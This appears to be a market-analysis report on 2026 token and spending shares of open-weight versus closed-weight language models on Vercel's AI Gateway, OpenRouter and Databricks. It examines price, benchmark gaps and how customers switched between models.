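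Some models stay in use much longer. The embedding model text-embedding-3-small dates from January 2024, and some teams on the gateway were still using it this autumn. Embedding models are awkward to replace because they turn text into lists of numbers, and one model's lists can't be compared with another's. A company that switches has to process its whole archive again. Customers of most language models face no similar obstacle to switching.

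If the August models' share of the gateway's traffic halves every six weeks, it would fall to about 16% by early December. The open-weight share in December therefore depends mostly on which models customers chose after August.

If *s* is the open-weight share today and *q* is the open-weight share of the traffic that moves to newer models, the overall share after *t* weeks is *q* + (*s* − *q*) × 2^(−*t*/6), so it moves towards *q* whatever its starting value. Open-weight models would have needed about nine-tenths of the traffic that moved to get from 56% in August to 70% in September, or less if customers were also still increasing their use of older open-weight models such as V4 Flash. If their share of the moving traffic then dropped to 40%, the overall share would fall from 70% to below half in under ten weeks.

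So the majority lasts only as long as open-weight labs keep winning most of the work that customers move. Their record so far is good. The open-weight share rose every month from April to September, and different labs drove it at different times. The investor Tunguz found a similar pattern on the rival gateway OpenRouter, where DeepSeek lost its early lead among open models to MiniMax and Kimi, and later releases changed the order again. Token use rose to a new plateau with each cluster of new models and did not fall back in between.

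A lab can also keep its customers when it changes models often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet family's traffic in its first full month, and Kimi K3 had nearly two-thirds of Kimi traffic within two weeks. Anthropic replaced its leading models several times between April and July, and its share of tokens stayed between 26% and 32%. If customers mostly replace each model with its successor, the share of a lab, or of open-weight models as a group, can stay stable even with a six-week half-life for individual models.

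But Google also had new models, and it lost most of its share in three months. It lost cheap, high-volume work, which is also where the open-weight majority comes from. OpenAI has shown that a closed-weight lab can grow quickly in this part of the market. Its tokens nearly doubled in July, growing as fast as those of the open-weight labs combined, and 85% of the increase went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model. Nano still cost more than twice as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 Flash. A closed-weight lab that matched that price could probably win back a lot of volume, particularly if a few heavy users account for most of the open-weight tokens, because then only a few companies would have to switch.

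## Why did developers send so much work to open-weight models?

Price is the obvious explanation, because the models that gained the most volume were among the cheapest on the gateway. Open-weight models were also getting better, and customers could switch to them easily. In June, a government order had also shown that access to a closed-weight model can end overnight. Each explanation implies a different pattern in which work moved and when.

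### What the models cost

Vercel compared the July prices of several cheap models with the gateway's average price per token:

| Model | Type | Price per token (gateway average = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open-weight | 6 |
| GPT-5-Nano (OpenAI) | closed-weight | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | closed-weight | just over 67 |
| Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, taken together | open-weight | at least 69 |

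The last row shows a minimum. DeepSeek's average rate cannot be lower than the price of its cheapest model, V4 Flash, and K3 and GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times that average. These two open-weight models therefore cost about as much per token as Anthropic's cheapest model, or more.

Open-weight models were still much cheaper than the models they competed with. GLM 5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.8, according to Vercel, and Mozilla puts K3's price at 30% of Claude Fable 5's. K3's price advantage over some other closed-weight models was smaller. It cost 60% as much as the model with the highest test score on 1 September, so that model must have cost about half as much as Fable 5.

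*Databricks*, a page by the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists November prices for the models that Databricks hosts. GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.10 per million tokens, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $0.20 and the full-size GLM-5.3 $0.90. The prices are for a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output tokens.

A low price per token does not always mean a low bill. Artificial Analysis also measures the average cost per task in its tests, which was $4.92 for GLM-5.3 and $3.29 for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.3 also scored much lower, 32 points against 46. The Flash version scored 28 and cost only $0.58 per task, so it was probably the better buy for many jobs.

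### Did customers follow the price?

The average price fell 13.6% in July. Vercel calculates that it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the whole fall came from customers switching to cheaper ones. Not all of these were open-weight. OpenAI's growth that month was mostly in GPT-5-Nano, a cheap closed-weight model. This suggests that many customers wanted a cheap model and did not much care whether its weights were public.

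Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, a quarter cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more per token. The teams that paid more had typically started with very cheap models. Some may have found that these models were not good enough, or taken on harder work.

DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August. Mozilla describes this as the first rise in an open model's list price and says output prices went up by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. If V4 Flash's total cost rose by as much, its price went from 6 on the scale above to between 14 and 29, so it may no longer have been cheaper than GPT-5-Nano. Yet the gateway's record day for open-weight models came six days after the increase, and their share kept rising in September.

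That doesn't show customers ignored the price increase. Six days is a short time to test and adopt a replacement, and customers who did leave DeepSeek could switch to another cheap open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3-Flash. V4 Flash also remained far cheaper than the average model.

### Why open weights tend to be cheap

A closed-weight lab decides who may run its model and at what price. If an open-weight lab charges far more than its model costs to run, any company with suitable hardware can download the weights and, if the licence allows, offer the model for less. That company does not have to recover the cost of training, so competition can push the price down towards the cost of chips, electricity and staff.

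On Vercel's gateway, price pressure from other hosts is mostly indirect, because the open-weight share counts only tokens that the four labs served themselves. The labs still have to keep their prices near what another host would charge. This pressure has limits, since DeepSeek raised its prices sharply and kept its customers.

Labs may also accept low margins in return for wider use. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing K3's weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help it compete with American systems.

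The models' design makes them cheaper to run. In a conventional "dense" network, every weight takes part in the calculation for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has parts of its network split into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion of them at a time. Dubach reports in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that Inkling, an American open-weight model, uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights.

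The arithmetic needed for each token depends mainly on how many weights the model uses for it, so Inkling needs roughly as much as a dense model less than a twentieth of its size. Whoever runs Inkling still has to keep all 975 billion weights in memory, which is expensive for a company with a few requests an hour but cheap per token for a provider whose customers keep the servers busy.

Closed-weight labs can use mixture-of-experts designs too, and probably do. The design helps explain why very large models have become affordable, but competition between hosts and the willingness of open-weight labs to sell cheaply better explain why open models cost less than closed ones.

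### How far behind are the best open-weight models?

A cheap model is useful only if it can do the job, and in 2023 open-weight models often could not. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four benchmarks from that period and got 39.9 for Meta's open-weight Llama 2, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A common way to measure the gap is to take an open model's score and count the time since a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December, no open model had done better, so the gap had grown to 93 days. It grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears, so the result depends on the measurement date.

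Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of it for computer security. Dborin's *Prediction* compares models on 18 benchmarks. Mozilla uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on how long a task can take a person before a model fails at it half the time.

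| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Dborin's 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| Mozilla's estimate from METR data | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
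| Barry's security index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka's comparison | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Most of these tests have public questions, which can end up in training data or influence what labs train for. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. If that difference still holds, the general indexes make open models look somewhat better than they are on unfamiliar work.

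Forecasts that the gap will close have a poor record so far. The gap was shrinking on Artificial Analysis's main index in June, and the title of Dborin's article predicts a frontier open model on 3 December 2026. Raschka's comparison from that date still showed a three-month gap. Dborin himself had found that the gap was flat across the wider set of 18 benchmarks.

Mozilla's figures lead to a similar forecast. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The task length that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a small change in either rate would move the date a lot.

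### Did better models cause the switch?

Open models do not seem to have been catching up when their share of the gateway's tokens began to rise sharply. Epoch AI measured the gap at about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

Open models were still improving in absolute terms, which may matter more. If they are about four months behind, the best one in August could do roughly what the best closed model did in April, when customers used closed models for nearly 90% of the gateway's tokens. Open models presumably became capable of a lot of that work over the summer, even though the best closed models had improved too.

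Much of the work didn't need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as jobs for cheaper systems. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. That is only a guess, but developers' complaints also suggest that open models are good enough for much of their work. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, only 17% named poor performance as a challenge with open models, which tied it for last among ten problems. High computing costs came first, at 27%.

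Kimi K3 is the best evidence that quality mattered. Customers could have used V4 Flash for a small fraction of the price, but they gave K3 long agent tasks within weeks of its release. Little of this work moved from older Kimi models. Some may have moved from closed models, but Vercel's comparison was within the Kimi family and would not show this.

Most of the open-weight volume, though, ran on much cheaper models, which are further behind than the estimates in the table suggest. GLM-5.3-Flash scores 28, well below K3.1 Pro's 46. For this part of the market, the important change was probably that very cheap models became good enough for simple, repetitive jobs.

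### Where closed models still lead

Mozilla's review shows how much the gap between open-weight and closed models varies by task. In August, K3 matched or beat the closed models at building websites and user interfaces, based on votes by developers who didn't know which model had written the code. It nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of agents using a computer's command line, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8.

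Fable 5 scored 86.6 on real software problems, and K3 scored 81.2. If those are percentages of problems solved, K3 failed about 40% more often. Fable 5 also led by 92 points on the Elo rating scale in professional work such as reports and analysis. With that lead, an evaluator comparing the two models' work would be expected to prefer Fable 5's about 63% of the time.

The largest difference was on very long documents. In a test of finding several planted facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. Mozilla notes that companies selling the models ran most of the tests behind its task comparison, so small differences in particular may not mean much.

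These results are consistent with customers keeping difficult or risky work on closed models and moving the rest to open ones. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, likewise predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation. Its long-run forecast depends more on economics than on the models' ability.

### One application, several models

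Developers can switch models by changing one line of code, so large customers can easily use many at once. According to Vercel, teams with more than 10 million requests in April regularly used an average of 35 models, while those with 1,000 to 10,000 requests averaged three.

The figure of 35 is based on a low threshold. A model counted as in regular use if a team sent it at least 100 requests that month, which for the largest teams is at most one request in 100,000, so some of the 35 may have been experiments or backups.

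Vercel describes a large application as a chain of steps, each handled by a model suited to it. Suppose the online shop's assistant receives a refund request for a damaged coat. A cheap model can sort the message and summarize the customer's long order history. An expensive model can then read the summary and the shop's rules and decide whether to grant the refund, and the cheap model can write the reply.

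In the following example, one unit is the gateway's average price per token. The cheap model costs a sixteenth of a unit per token, as V4 Flash did in July, and the expensive model costs two units.

| Step | Model | Tokens | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the message | cheap | 500 | 31 |
| Summarise the history | cheap | 12,000 | 750 |
| Decide on the refund | expensive | 3,000 | 6,000 |
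| Write the reply | cheap | 1,500 | 94 |
| Total | | 17,000 | 6,875 |

Running every step on the expensive model would cost 34,000 units, so the split saves about 80%. A mistake in the summary could still lead to a wrong refund, so the shop would have to check that the cheap model keeps the important details.

The cheap model handles 82% of the tokens. If the shop had been using Google's Gemini Flash for those steps and replaced it with V4 Flash, 82% of its tokens would move to an open-weight model without any change to how it decides on refunds. Many such replacements would produce roughly what happened between April and July, when Google lost most of its share and Anthropic's stayed close to 30%.

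The choice of model for each step can also be automatic. Databricks introduced a feature in August that selects one for each coding task.

After changing the line of code, a team still has to find out whether the new model works, which is harder. Dubach kept his usual coding tool, Claude Code, and sent its requests to Kimi K3 instead of a Claude model. His tools and settings stayed the same, but K3 felt very slow at first. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of developers named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing models as a problem.

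Hosting is often a bigger obstacle. Mozilla reports that developers who had given up on open models named operational problems more often than those still using them, and that this was the main difference between the two groups. A gateway customer can leave hosting and maintenance to the provider, which removes much of that burden.

Easy switching helps explain why the share changed so quickly, but not why customers moved toward open-weight models. Customers could switch just as easily in April, when open-weight models had only 11% of the tokens, and they could go back to a closed model by changing the same line of code.

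### Did the Fable 5 suspension push customers away?

The US export-control directive kept Fable 5 offline from 12 to 30 June. Companies whose products depended on it would have had good reason to look for a model that no single lab or government could switch off so easily.

When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Vercel concludes that the work now came from different customers, which could mean most of the original users had left permanently.

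The share of July teams that were new could also mean very little, because the model was available for only about four days in June but for all of July. Suppose 100 teams tried it in June. If 100 teams used it in July and 90 were new, only 10 of the June teams came back. If 1,000 used it in July and 900 were new, all 100 came back. Vercel gives the percentage but not the number of teams, so either is possible. The steady volume doesn't show which happened, since the July teams may have used the model less often.

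Even if many of the original users left, they may not have chosen an open-weight model, since the most obvious replacement was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Most of June's open-weight growth went to DeepSeek, whose cheap models are an unlikely substitute for Anthropic's most expensive one. GLM 5.2 was a closer match and became available to developers four days after the suspension began. Many teams tried it with small amounts of work, which could mean they wanted a backup, but teams often try new models that way.

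Fable 5 also handled too few tokens to account for much of the 45-point rise in the open-weight share between April and August. It initially received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. At that rate, even if the two models had handled all of Anthropic's 32% share of the gateway's tokens in June, with requests of equal length, Fable 5 would have had only about 6% of the gateway's tokens.

According to Kitson, most teams using Fable 5 cut back in August, when it was fully available, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 is cheaper but also closed-weight, so price is a more likely reason for the switch than fear of losing access.

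The gateway's figures are also a poor measure of that fear. A company that wanted secure access could run an open-weight model on its own computers or pay an American host to do so, and neither choice would add to Vercel's open-weight share under the four-lab rule. Customers who buy directly from DeepSeek or Moonshot still depend on one foreign company to keep its service running, although they could move to another copy of the model if it stopped.

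### Which explanations hold up?

Price is the best-supported explanation. It fits where the volume went, including the growth of GPT-5-Nano, and it explains why Google lost far more of its share than Anthropic did. People in the industry gave Axios the same explanation. Augusto Marietti, the chief executive of Kong, said that use of open models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive". Kong, like Vercel, sells gateway software, so he has an interest in companies using many models.

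Cheap models were available well before April, so price can't be the whole explanation. The models also had to be good enough, and the benchmarks and the demand for K3 suggest that by summer they were, at least for a lot of routine work. The evidence for quality is weaker than the evidence for price, because Vercel does not report how well the models performed. Developers can easily switch models on Vercel's gateway, which probably made the change faster there than among companies tied to one lab.

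There is little evidence that the Fable 5 suspension contributed much, though it may have persuaded some teams to keep an open-weight model ready. Traffic records show which models customers chose but not why. If a few heavy users accounted for most of the open-weight tokens, their particular reasons could matter more than any general trend.

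## Why did more than half the tokens bring in only 14% of the spending?

In August, a closed-weight token on the gateway cost nearly eight times as much as an open-weight one. Most of the expensive tokens were Anthropic's, and customers kept buying them while sending more and more of their other work to cheap models.

### How Vercel estimates spending

Vercel calculates spending from each lab's published list prices rather than from what customers paid. It uses list prices because some teams pay the labs directly through their own accounts, and it wanted figures that were comparable across all teams. Two customers who send the same request to the same model therefore add the same amount to the index, even if one has negotiated a discount.

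If customers got discounts on closed-weight models, the true open-weight share of spending would be higher than 14%. Suppose closed-weight customers paid 30% below list price on average and open-weight customers paid full price. For every $100 of estimated spending, closed-weight labs would have received about $60 instead of $86, and the open-weight labs' $14 would be 19% of the real total. Discounts on open-weight models would have the opposite effect. The two groups of labs would have received equal amounts only if closed-weight customers got an average discount of 84%, so discounts can't explain most of the gap.

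The pricing of cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed, could also affect the spending figures. Databricks also values its gateway traffic at list prices, but it applies the lower cached rate to this text. Vercel's notes mention only the list price. If Vercel applied the full input rate to cached text, it would overstate spending on agents, which send the same text many times.

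Even the price of a single model depends on such choices. Tunguz gives $20 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5 in one comparison and about $10 in another, based on data about business purchases. Different proportions of input, cached and output tokens could easily produce a gap of that size.

### The price ratio

Dividing a group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its price relative to the gateway's average. In August, closed-weight models accounted for 86% of the spending and 44% of the tokens, so their tokens cost 86/44, or 1.95 times the average. Open-weight tokens cost 14/56, or a quarter of the average. Closed-weight tokens therefore cost about 7.8 times as much as open-weight tokens, the same ratio Vaughan-Nichols calculated.

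| Month | Open-weight share of spending | Open-weight price (average = 100) | Closed-weight price (average = 100) | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | just under 4% | 14 | 135 | about 10 |
| July | 8.6% | 24 | 143 | 6.0 |
| August | 14% | 25 | 195 | 7.8 |

Vercel put the open-weight price in June at about a tenth of the gateway's average. Calculated from Vercel's own figures for shares of tokens and spending, the price was about a seventh of the average and a tenth of the closed-weight price.

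The ratio of 7.8 compares average spending per token across all the closed models customers used with the average across all the open-weight ones, including some very expensive closed models and some very cheap open-weight ones. The saving from replacing a particular closed model could therefore be much larger or smaller than the 87% the ratio implies.

### Why the average price fell by 23%

The average price per token on the gateway fell 23.2% in August. The shift to open-weight models was large enough to explain this on its own. With July's average price set at 100, an open-weight token cost 24 and a closed-weight token 143. If those prices had stayed fixed while the open-weight share of tokens rose from 36% to 56%, the average would have fallen by about 24%, to 0.56 × 24 + 0.44 × 143, or about 76.

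This calculation uses only the published shares and assumes that Vercel classified models the same way in both months. If Vercel adopted a wider definition of open-weight in September, up to 47% of July's tokens might have met it. For a rise from 47% to 56%, the predicted fall would be only 13% or 14%.

The same method works for July. The first row of the table below uses the previous month's prices, and the next two rows show how much the price changes within each group added or subtracted.

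| Contribution to the change in average price (percentage points) | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Larger open-weight share of tokens | −8.5 | −23.8 |
| Change in the average closed-weight price | −7.6 | +3.2 |
| Change in the average open-weight price | +2.5 | −2.6 |
| Total | −13.6 | −23.2 |

Vercel attributed all of July's fall to customers' choice of models, based on a test it ran. By this report's calculation, only about three-fifths of the fall came from the move to open-weight models. Most of the rest came from customers of closed-weight models choosing cheaper ones, such as GPT-5-Nano.

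In August, by contrast, the average closed-weight price rose by about 5%, even though many teams were moving from Fable 5 to a model at half the price. This is probably because cheap closed-weight models lost the most usage to open-weight ones, so the remaining closed-weight tokens were more expensive on average. If so, many customers who switched saved much less than the gap between 143 and 24 suggests, because their previous models were already cheap.

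The average price per token can also fall without anyone saving money. If a company spends $1,000 a month on Claude and then adds the same number of tokens from a cheaper model for $50, its average price falls by almost half, but its bill rises by 5%.

Cost per token changed much less for established customers than the average suggests. For teams that passed 10 million tokens in both July and August, Kitson reports a median fall of 7.6%, after 2.9% the month before. The average includes teams that were new in August and gives more weight to the heaviest users. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, cites a 281-fold gap in spending between the median enterprise AI user and the user at the 99th percentile.

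### Was August the third fall in a row?

Kitson describes August's fall in price as the third consecutive monthly decline. The price rose almost 20% in May, so the three months must be June, July and August. But Vercel had called June flat, with volume up 29% and spending up 27%, figures that imply a price fall of between 1% and 2%. Kitson's description is technically right, but it makes the trend look longer than it was, because nearly all of the decline came in July and August.

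According to Host Hunters, spending grew 43% in May while tokens grew only 20%, so the average price per token rose. July's fall only brought it back to about its April level, and by August it was roughly 22% below April.

### Where the money stayed

Anthropic's share of spending barely changed while the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% to 56%.

| Month | Anthropic | Four open-weight labs | Everyone else |
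|---|---|---|---|
| April | 61% | under 4% | at least 35% |
| May | 65% | under 4% | at least 31% |
| June | 61% | just under 4% | about 35% |
| July | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| August | 64% | 14% | 22% |

Between June and August, the open-weight labs' share of spending rose by about ten percentage points and Anthropic's rose by three. Google, OpenAI, xAI and the smaller labs together lost thirteen points. Vercel says Google accounted for most of the July fall in the big American labs' combined share. So the open-weight labs mostly took share from Anthropic's closed-weight rivals.

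A smaller share of spending can still be a larger amount of money. Total spending on the gateway was about two and a half times as high in July as in April, and spending on Anthropic's models grew slightly faster than that. Spending on closed-weight models would have fallen in August only if the gateway's total grew by less than about 6%, and spending on Anthropic's models only if the total grew by less than about 2%.

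Customers did economise within Anthropic's range. Claude Fable 5 fell from 13.2% of the gateway's spending in July to 4.9% in August, while Opus 5 rose to 22.5%. Many teams replaced Fable 5 with Opus 5, but Opus 5 costs about half as much per token, so the 8.3 points Fable 5 lost would have added only about four points to Opus 5's share. Most of that share must have come from elsewhere, probably from Opus 4.8, which had the highest spending of any model in July.

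Customers of Anthropic's most expensive model could cut costs by switching to a cheaper Anthropic model, and the company kept much of their money. Vercel had written in its August issue that "Cutting costs on Anthropic means leaving Anthropic", but that was true only for customers who wanted the lowest price, because the lab sells no very cheap model.

Data from Ramp, a business payments company, help check Vercel's estimates. Fortune reports that Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent on them. Fable 5 tokens therefore cost about twice as much as Anthropic's other tokens. On Vercel's gateway, Fable 5 accounted for about 20% of spending on Anthropic's models in July, so gateway customers seem to have been more willing than Ramp's to pay for the top model.

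Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, argues that Fable 5 shows the limit of what businesses will pay for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. He also writes that the growth of open-source models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp and Vercel have different groups of customers, so this is useful support for the claim that spending did not move away from those two companies over the summer.

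### A wider price gap inside OpenAI

OpenAI sells both expensive and very cheap models, and spending on them is as uneven as spending across the gateway. Kitson gives figures for 4 to 16 September, just after GPT-6 Astra arrived at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra and Sol together accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and 71% of its spending. Two cheap models, Luna and Nano, had more than twice as many tokens as Astra and Sol but a ninth of the spending.

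An Astra or Sol token therefore cost, on average, at least 18 times as much as a Luna or Nano token, which is more than double the gap between closed-weight and open-weight models in August. All of these OpenAI models are closed-weight, and the cheap ones process most of the company's tokens for a small share of the money. A headline about that would have been just as accurate as the one about open weights.

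The pattern may be stronger on the gateway than in OpenAI's business as a whole. In Ramp's data, Sol had 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of its spending, so its tokens cost slightly less than OpenAI's average. OpenAI's cheapest models probably make up a much smaller share of use among Ramp's customers than on the gateway.

### Which work goes to expensive models?

Vercel attributes the spending gap to how much harm a mistake can do. It says a personal assistant can run on a cheap model because a user will notice a bad answer and ask again, but an error by a back-office agent, which handles a company's internal administration, can cause legal or financial trouble.

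A small difference in error rates could support a large price gap. Suppose a job costs 5 cents on a cheap model and 39 cents on an expensive one, which is August's ratio of 7.8. If the expensive model makes two fewer mistakes in every hundred jobs, the extra 34 cents is worth paying whenever a mistake costs more than $17. A bad film recommendation costs far less than that, but paying the same invoice twice usually costs more.

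Most of Vercel's figures fit the explanation:

- Back-office agents had 5% of tokens and 14% of spending in June, so their tokens cost 2.8 times the average. Vercel reports a ratio of roughly two and a half for July.
- Applications for businesses had 46% of tokens and 60% of spending in June. Consumer applications had 43% of tokens and 26% of spending, which makes a business token about twice as expensive as a consumer one.
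- Personal assistants had 40% of tokens and 20% of spending in April, or half the average price.
- Coding agents were close to the average in April, with 20% of tokens and 22% of spending.

The first index contradicts the first of these points. It lists back-office agents at 15% of April's tokens and only 6% of the cost, which would make their work some of the cheapest on the gateway. Vercel probably swapped the two numbers. Switching them back would put the cost per back-office token at about 2.6 times the average, which is in line with June and July and fits the text beside the figures. The same index attributes 71% of back-office tokens to Anthropic, which would be hard to reconcile with unusually cheap work.

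The same division exists within coding. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of coding tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of coding spending. Some developers may use only one of the two. Others probably have a cheap model search files and run tests, and save the expensive one for designing a change or finding a difficult bug.

There are possible reasons for the pattern besides how serious mistakes are. Businesses can often charge more for their applications than the makers of free consumer products can, so they can afford better models. Some tasks may also be too hard for a cheap model, even if mistakes would do little harm. Vercel's figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

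### Open-weight models that earn more

Open-weight models' share of tokens nearly tripled between April and June, but their share of spending stayed under 4%. The extreme case is DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most used model on the gateway in July. It had nearly a fifth of that month's tokens but brought in only about 1.2% of the spending, because its price per token was a sixteenth of the average.

In July, the open-weight share of spending more than doubled, to 8.6%. Vercel attributes over 90% of the growth to Moonshot and Z.ai, the makers of the relatively expensive Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Moonshot's share of spending quadrupled to 2.3%, so Z.ai's rose by about two and a half points. DeepSeek's share hardly moved even though its volume grew. For the first time, customers were paying substantial amounts to use open-weight models for long agent tasks, which had mostly gone to closed labs.

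In August, the average price of open-weight tokens fell relative to that of other tokens. At July's relative prices, 56% of the tokens would have brought in about 17.5% of the spending. The actual share was 14%, because much of the new volume came from cheap models. Open-weight labs still took a larger share of the spending than in July, because they sold many more tokens, though at a lower average price.

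### A lasting division or a delay?

These figures may mean that the market has split permanently. The State of AI's *Open Source Is Winning the Token War* cites Jesse Zhang, chief executive of the AI company Decagon, who says that companies, including his own, move mature AI applications to lighter and cheaper models, yet spending on the most advanced models holds up. This can continue for a long time if companies keep starting new and difficult projects on the best models as they move older ones to cheaper models.

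Tunguz also expects spending to settle as companies sign contracts with one or two vendors and keep using the first model that does a valuable job well. That fits Anthropic's steady share, but customers on Vercel's gateway replace individual models much faster than this suggests.

Spending on open-weight models may also lag behind their use. Companies might first try an open-weight model on simple jobs, then trust it with more valuable ones. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 would fit the early stage of such a shift.

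DeepSeek's accounts give some support to the idea of a delay. According to Fortune, it had revenue of about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times as much as in all of 2025. That is still little for a lab that was processing a quarter of the gateway's tokens. Its sales of access to its models had a gross margin of 82.9%, so direct costs took only about 17% of that revenue. Even at its low prices, DeepSeek charged more than the models cost to run, though the company as a whole still made a loss.

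Open-weight labs would also earn a larger share simply by continuing to gain tokens. The table shows what share of spending would follow from different shares of tokens:

| Closed price ÷ open price | 56% of tokens | 70% of tokens | 80% of tokens | 90% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, as in July | 18% | 28% | 40% | 60% |
| 7.8, as in August | 14% | 23% | 34% | 54% |
| 10, as in June | 11% | 19% | 29% | 47% |

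By October, heise online was reporting an open-weight token share above 70%, which at August's price ratio would mean about 23% of spending. At that ratio, open-weight models would need about 89% of all tokens to account for half of spending. DeepSeek's mid-August price increase would raise the open-weight share of spending, but if cheap closed-weight models kept losing usage, the average closed-weight token would become more expensive and the price gap would widen again. Blake reports that the open-weight share of volume also rose on Databricks' gateway, from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

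Early September is a better test of demand for expensive models, and it suggests that the division between them and open-weight models will last. In its first 12 days on the gateway, GPT-6 Astra took 7.7% of all spending. Claude Fable 5.1, launched two days earlier at the same price, took 3.7% over the same period. Since Astra made up between 28% and 39% of OpenAI's spending for most of that time, OpenAI must have had roughly 20% to 28% of the gateway's total. In August, OpenAI, Google, xAI and all the smaller labs outside the four had shared 22%. OpenAI therefore probably gained substantial spending from an expensive closed-weight model in the same month that open-weight models passed 70% of tokens, though some of that spending may have come from teams trying out a new release.

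The delay seems more plausible in the middle of the market, where Google lost spending and K3 and GLM 5.2 gained it. By August, there was little sign of a delay among Anthropic's customers.

In *Patience on AI*, Patience (2026) makes a different argument, that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". If a nearly equivalent open model is available, a closed-weight lab can't charge much more than customers would pay for that model plus the trouble of switching. Patience notes that Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in October but more slowly than before, which could have many causes. In July, the average price of an OpenAI token on the gateway fell to 58% of its June level as customers added work on Nano. Models at the top of the range did not yet face such pressure, since OpenAI launched Astra at twice the price of Sol and it brought in a third of OpenAI's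 gateway spending within two days.

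## Do other platforms show an open-weight majority?

OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, also shows an open-weight majority. Its open-weight share passed half around June 2026, about two months before Vercel's did. On the gateway run by Databricks, whose customers are mostly established companies, the open-weight share more than quadrupled between July and November but was still below a third.

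| Platform | Who uses it | Which tokens the share covers | Latest open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's AI Gateway | Teams building web applications | All tokens on the gateway | Over 70% (September) |
| OpenRouter | Developers and individual users in many countries | All tokens except those in requests that users keep private | Very probably over half (week to 22 November) |
| Databricks' Unity Gateway | Mostly established companies | Only tokens for models that Databricks hosts | 30.9% (2 November) |

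### OpenRouter in 2025

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. At that time OpenRouter offered over 300 models from more than 60 providers, and over half of its use came from outside the United States.

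The researchers used OpenRouter's record of each request, which includes the time, model, provider and number of tokens but not the text. They added up input and output tokens for each week, counting reasoning tokens as output, and classed a model as open if its weights were public. This definition is wider than Vercel's four-lab rule because it covers every open-weight model, whoever made or ran it. To find out what people used the models for, the researchers used software that sorts about 0.25% of prompts by subject.

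Open-weight models had about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. They averaged about 27% over the year, split almost evenly between Chinese models (13.0%) and models from elsewhere (13.7%). Tunguz (2025), also using OpenRouter's data, put the share at 22% to 25% for most of the year, with a short peak of 35%.

Both thought the share had more or less settled. Aubakirova and colleagues described an equilibrium at roughly 30%, and Tunguz argued that demand responded only weakly to price, since open models were already 10 to 100 times cheaper. The share then doubled within about six months. Low prices alone were evidently not enough in 2025, which fits the view that cheap models also had to become good enough.

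Much of the early open-weight use was for entertainment. Roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, while programming made up only 15% to 20%. Chinese open models were used more for technical work, with 33% of tokens going to roleplay and 39% to programming and other technology. OpenRouter's 2025 figures therefore describe a rather different group of users from the businesses and app developers on Vercel's gateway.

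### Two counts of the June majority

Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) uses OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten largest labs. In March, closed-weight labs accounted for 60% of the ten labs' tokens and open-weight labs for 40%. By mid-June, the shares had reversed. Tunguz found a larger open-weight share, 69.1%, at around the same time.

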